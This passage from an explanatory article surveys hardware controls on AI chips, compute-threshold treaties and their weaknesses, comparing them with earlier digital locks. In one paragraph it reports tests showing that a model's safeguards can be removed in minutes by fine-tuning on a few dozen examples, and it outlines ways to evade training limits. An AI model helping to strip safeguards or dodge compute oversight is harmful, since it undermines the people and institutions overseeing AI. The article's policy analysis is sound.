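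Congress still had to pass the defense bill, and President Trump, who had not endorsed the chip measures, had to sign it. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expected him to sign because Trump wanted the military spending. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a campaign group on AI safety, put the chance of at least a couple of the chip measures passing at up to 65% (Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*).

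### Bostrom's vulnerable world

A chip that reports its country helps to enforce one trade rule, but some writers have argued for far more extensive oversight. The best-known argument does not depend on AI. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, or gray, with mixed effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He thought humanity had avoided one so far mostly by luck, and he pointed out that people cannot uninvent a technology.

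In his main example, Bostrom asked what would have happened if physicists had found that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some metal, glass and an electric current. A real bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which is hard to make without the resources of a state. With the easier weapon, deterrence would fail, because in a large population somebody is always willing to cause mass destruction whatever the punishment. If one person in a million were willing, a world of eight billion people would contain 8,000 of them, and police who stopped 99% would still miss 80.

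Punishing people afterward would therefore be useless, and the authorities in every country would have to prevent nearly every attempt. Bostrom concluded that a civilization facing such an invention could survive only with extremely effective preventive policing, strong global government, or both, depending on the type of danger. To show what the policing might involve, he described a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Computers screen the recordings, and officials review anything suspicious.

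He presented this as an illustration of what might be necessary and warned that such a system could entrench a tyranny. He claimed only that it would be unreasonable to feel sure that no black ball exists, not that he knew one did. A critic can accept every step of this argument and still reject the monitoring, because a permanent world tyranny might be as bad as the disaster the monitoring was meant to prevent, and more likely.

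Bostrom's argument concerns harms that partial restrictions can't prevent, because a single success is enough. If an AI model could guide an amateur through making a pandemic virus, a computer that runs it might come close to the easily made bomb in his argument. Supporters of chip controls hope for a less intrusive solution, in which advanced chips are a scarce material that inspectors can monitor instead of people, as enriched uranium is for nuclear bombs.

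### Treaties with compute thresholds

Ansari describes several proposals based on this idea. The researcher Haydn Belfield has suggested a Secure Chips Agreement modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Ramiah and others have proposed a "Global Compute Pause Button" that would combine a registry of chips with licenses and built-in caps on operations. Other proposals would create an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites.

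In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California group that considers superhuman AI likely to cause human extinction, published a full draft treaty. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require monitoring of those between 10^22 and 10^24. Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips in a facility that inspectors can monitor. The treaty would also restrict research that makes training more efficient.

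If an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, an unmonitored cluster of 16 would take 18 days to reach the monitored range at 10^22 operations and about five years to reach the banned range at 10^24. Reaching the banned range in a reasonable time would therefore require many more chips.

A limit that applies only to training runs is easy to evade. Ansari cites a calculation that a developer could have split the training of the language model BLOOM, which took 5.8 × 10^23 operations, into 58 pieces of 10^22 operations each and spread them among cloud companies that do not share information. A developer could also train a large model in secret and use it to teach a smaller one that stays under the limit.

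Better algorithms weaken a fixed limit on computation even if everyone obeys it. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take 10^22 in about four and a half years. This explains why the draft treaty restricts research as well as chips, but restricting research makes the proposal much harder to accept. Inspectors can find a data center by its electricity use, but they would have more trouble finding a better algorithm, which may begin as a few pages of notes.

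### Claims for and against the comparison with earlier locks

Both supporters and opponents of these plans draw on the history of digital locks. They disagree about which parts of it apply.

#### Data centers and home computers

Supporters say that AI chips are much easier to control than the devices Senator Hollings wanted to regulate in 2002, which included nearly every machine that could play a film. O'Gara and colleagues argue that only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, on clusters that can exceed 100,000 chips, and that rules can target these companies without affecting startups and university researchers. Clusters of that size also need so much power and cooling that they are hard to hide.

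Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, disagrees. Ansari quotes his view that AI computation is "just distributed computing", and that governing it would require total control over networks of computers. The objection resembles Doctorow's argument that nobody can make a computer that runs every program except one. Companies have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on machines spread over several continents, using ordinary internet connections. These models are far smaller than the leading ones, and Ansari quotes researchers who say it is unclear whether the method can keep up with them.

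#### Copies

The film industry's locks failed because one person could open a disc and share the film with everyone. O'Gara and colleagues stress that a chip is different because nobody can duplicate it. A smuggler who defeats the lock on one chip has only one working chip, and Ansari considers it economically implausible for even a state to open and alter thousands of them individually. A flaw in the design, however, might let the same attack work on every chip of that model.

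A trained model, by contrast, is a file. Gomes counts more than two million public models on the website Hugging Face and notes that free programs can run compressed versions on home computers. According to UK AI Security Institute tests he cites, users can remove a model's safeguards in minutes with a few dozen training examples. Gomes argues that restricting the files deals with only part of the problem and may push their use out of regulators' sight. He wants controls in the chips, combined with software safeguards, oversight institutions and legal liability. But home computers already have chips without such controls, and he lists this older hardware among the unsolved problems.

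Petrie and colleagues suggest that a guarantee processor could keep a model encrypted and release it only to approved devices. Film studios used disc players in much the same way, although data centers can be better guarded than homes. The protection would end for any model that someone copied in unencrypted form.

#### States as owners

A state that owns AI chips has resources that no DVD owner had. Ansari distinguishes three kinds of attacker: companies that want to avoid a fee, well-funded groups that can attack a few chips with commercial equipment, and states with laboratories that can rewire a chip's circuits. A state might also plant a backdoor at the factory, which would affect a whole production run.

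According to the review, the lock does not have to withstand all of this, but breaking it should cost companies and groups more than complying, and an attack by a state should leave traces that inspectors can find. Similarly, the IAEA can't stop a government from diverting uranium, but it tries to notice soon enough for other countries to react. A treaty partner that learned of an attack could respond with sanctions or leave the treaty, whereas a film studio gained nothing from knowing that somebody had copied a disc.

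States can also refuse the chips. Petrie and colleagues first imagined chips that checked compliance entirely by themselves, but now think this is unlikely to be feasible, partly because governments would see it as a violation of their sovereignty. China's reaction to the H20, which has not been shown to contain such a system, suggests how a rival might respond to a chip that does.

#### Inspection

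Data centers are few enough for governments to inspect in person, whereas no government could have visited every home to look for altered video players. Ansari counts physical inspection among the methods that need no new technology. Inspectors could compare serial numbers with a registry, take chips away for testing and check enclosures for cuts. They could then catch an owner who has extracted a key, which a remote check can't do.

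Inspections are labor-intensive, however, and cover only the sites that inspectors know about. Supporters propose to find undeclared sites from their power use, their heat or gaps in the registry. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would mistake other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, for AI training.

#### Who holds the keys

Nvidia objects to off-switches because anyone who stole or misused the key would gain power over every chip, including those in hospital scanners and air traffic systems. Supporters answer that AI chip controls need not work like Clipper, in which one government held all the keys. Petrie and colleagues want an open-source design that every country can examine, and would let several governments share control.

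The voting rule would matter a great deal. Suppose five governments share the power to license chips. If all five must sign each license, any one of them can shut down every chip by refusing. If three signatures are enough, it takes three refusals to shut them down, but three governments can also shut out the other two. Ansari reports that nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail.

O'Gara and colleagues also mention that controls in the hardware could benefit manufacturers. Some customers have connected large numbers of Nvidia's cheaper gaming chips to train AI, which breaks the company's terms of service, and the controls could help Nvidia stop this. A critic of earlier locks would see this as a warning, because printer makers used a similar check to keep customers from refilling cartridges.

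Petrie and colleagues would limit the key holders in another way, with a list of permitted uses that no later update could remove. An owner could then be sure of some uses even if every government involved turned hostile. The list would have to be right from the start, because nobody could remove a use that later proved dangerous.
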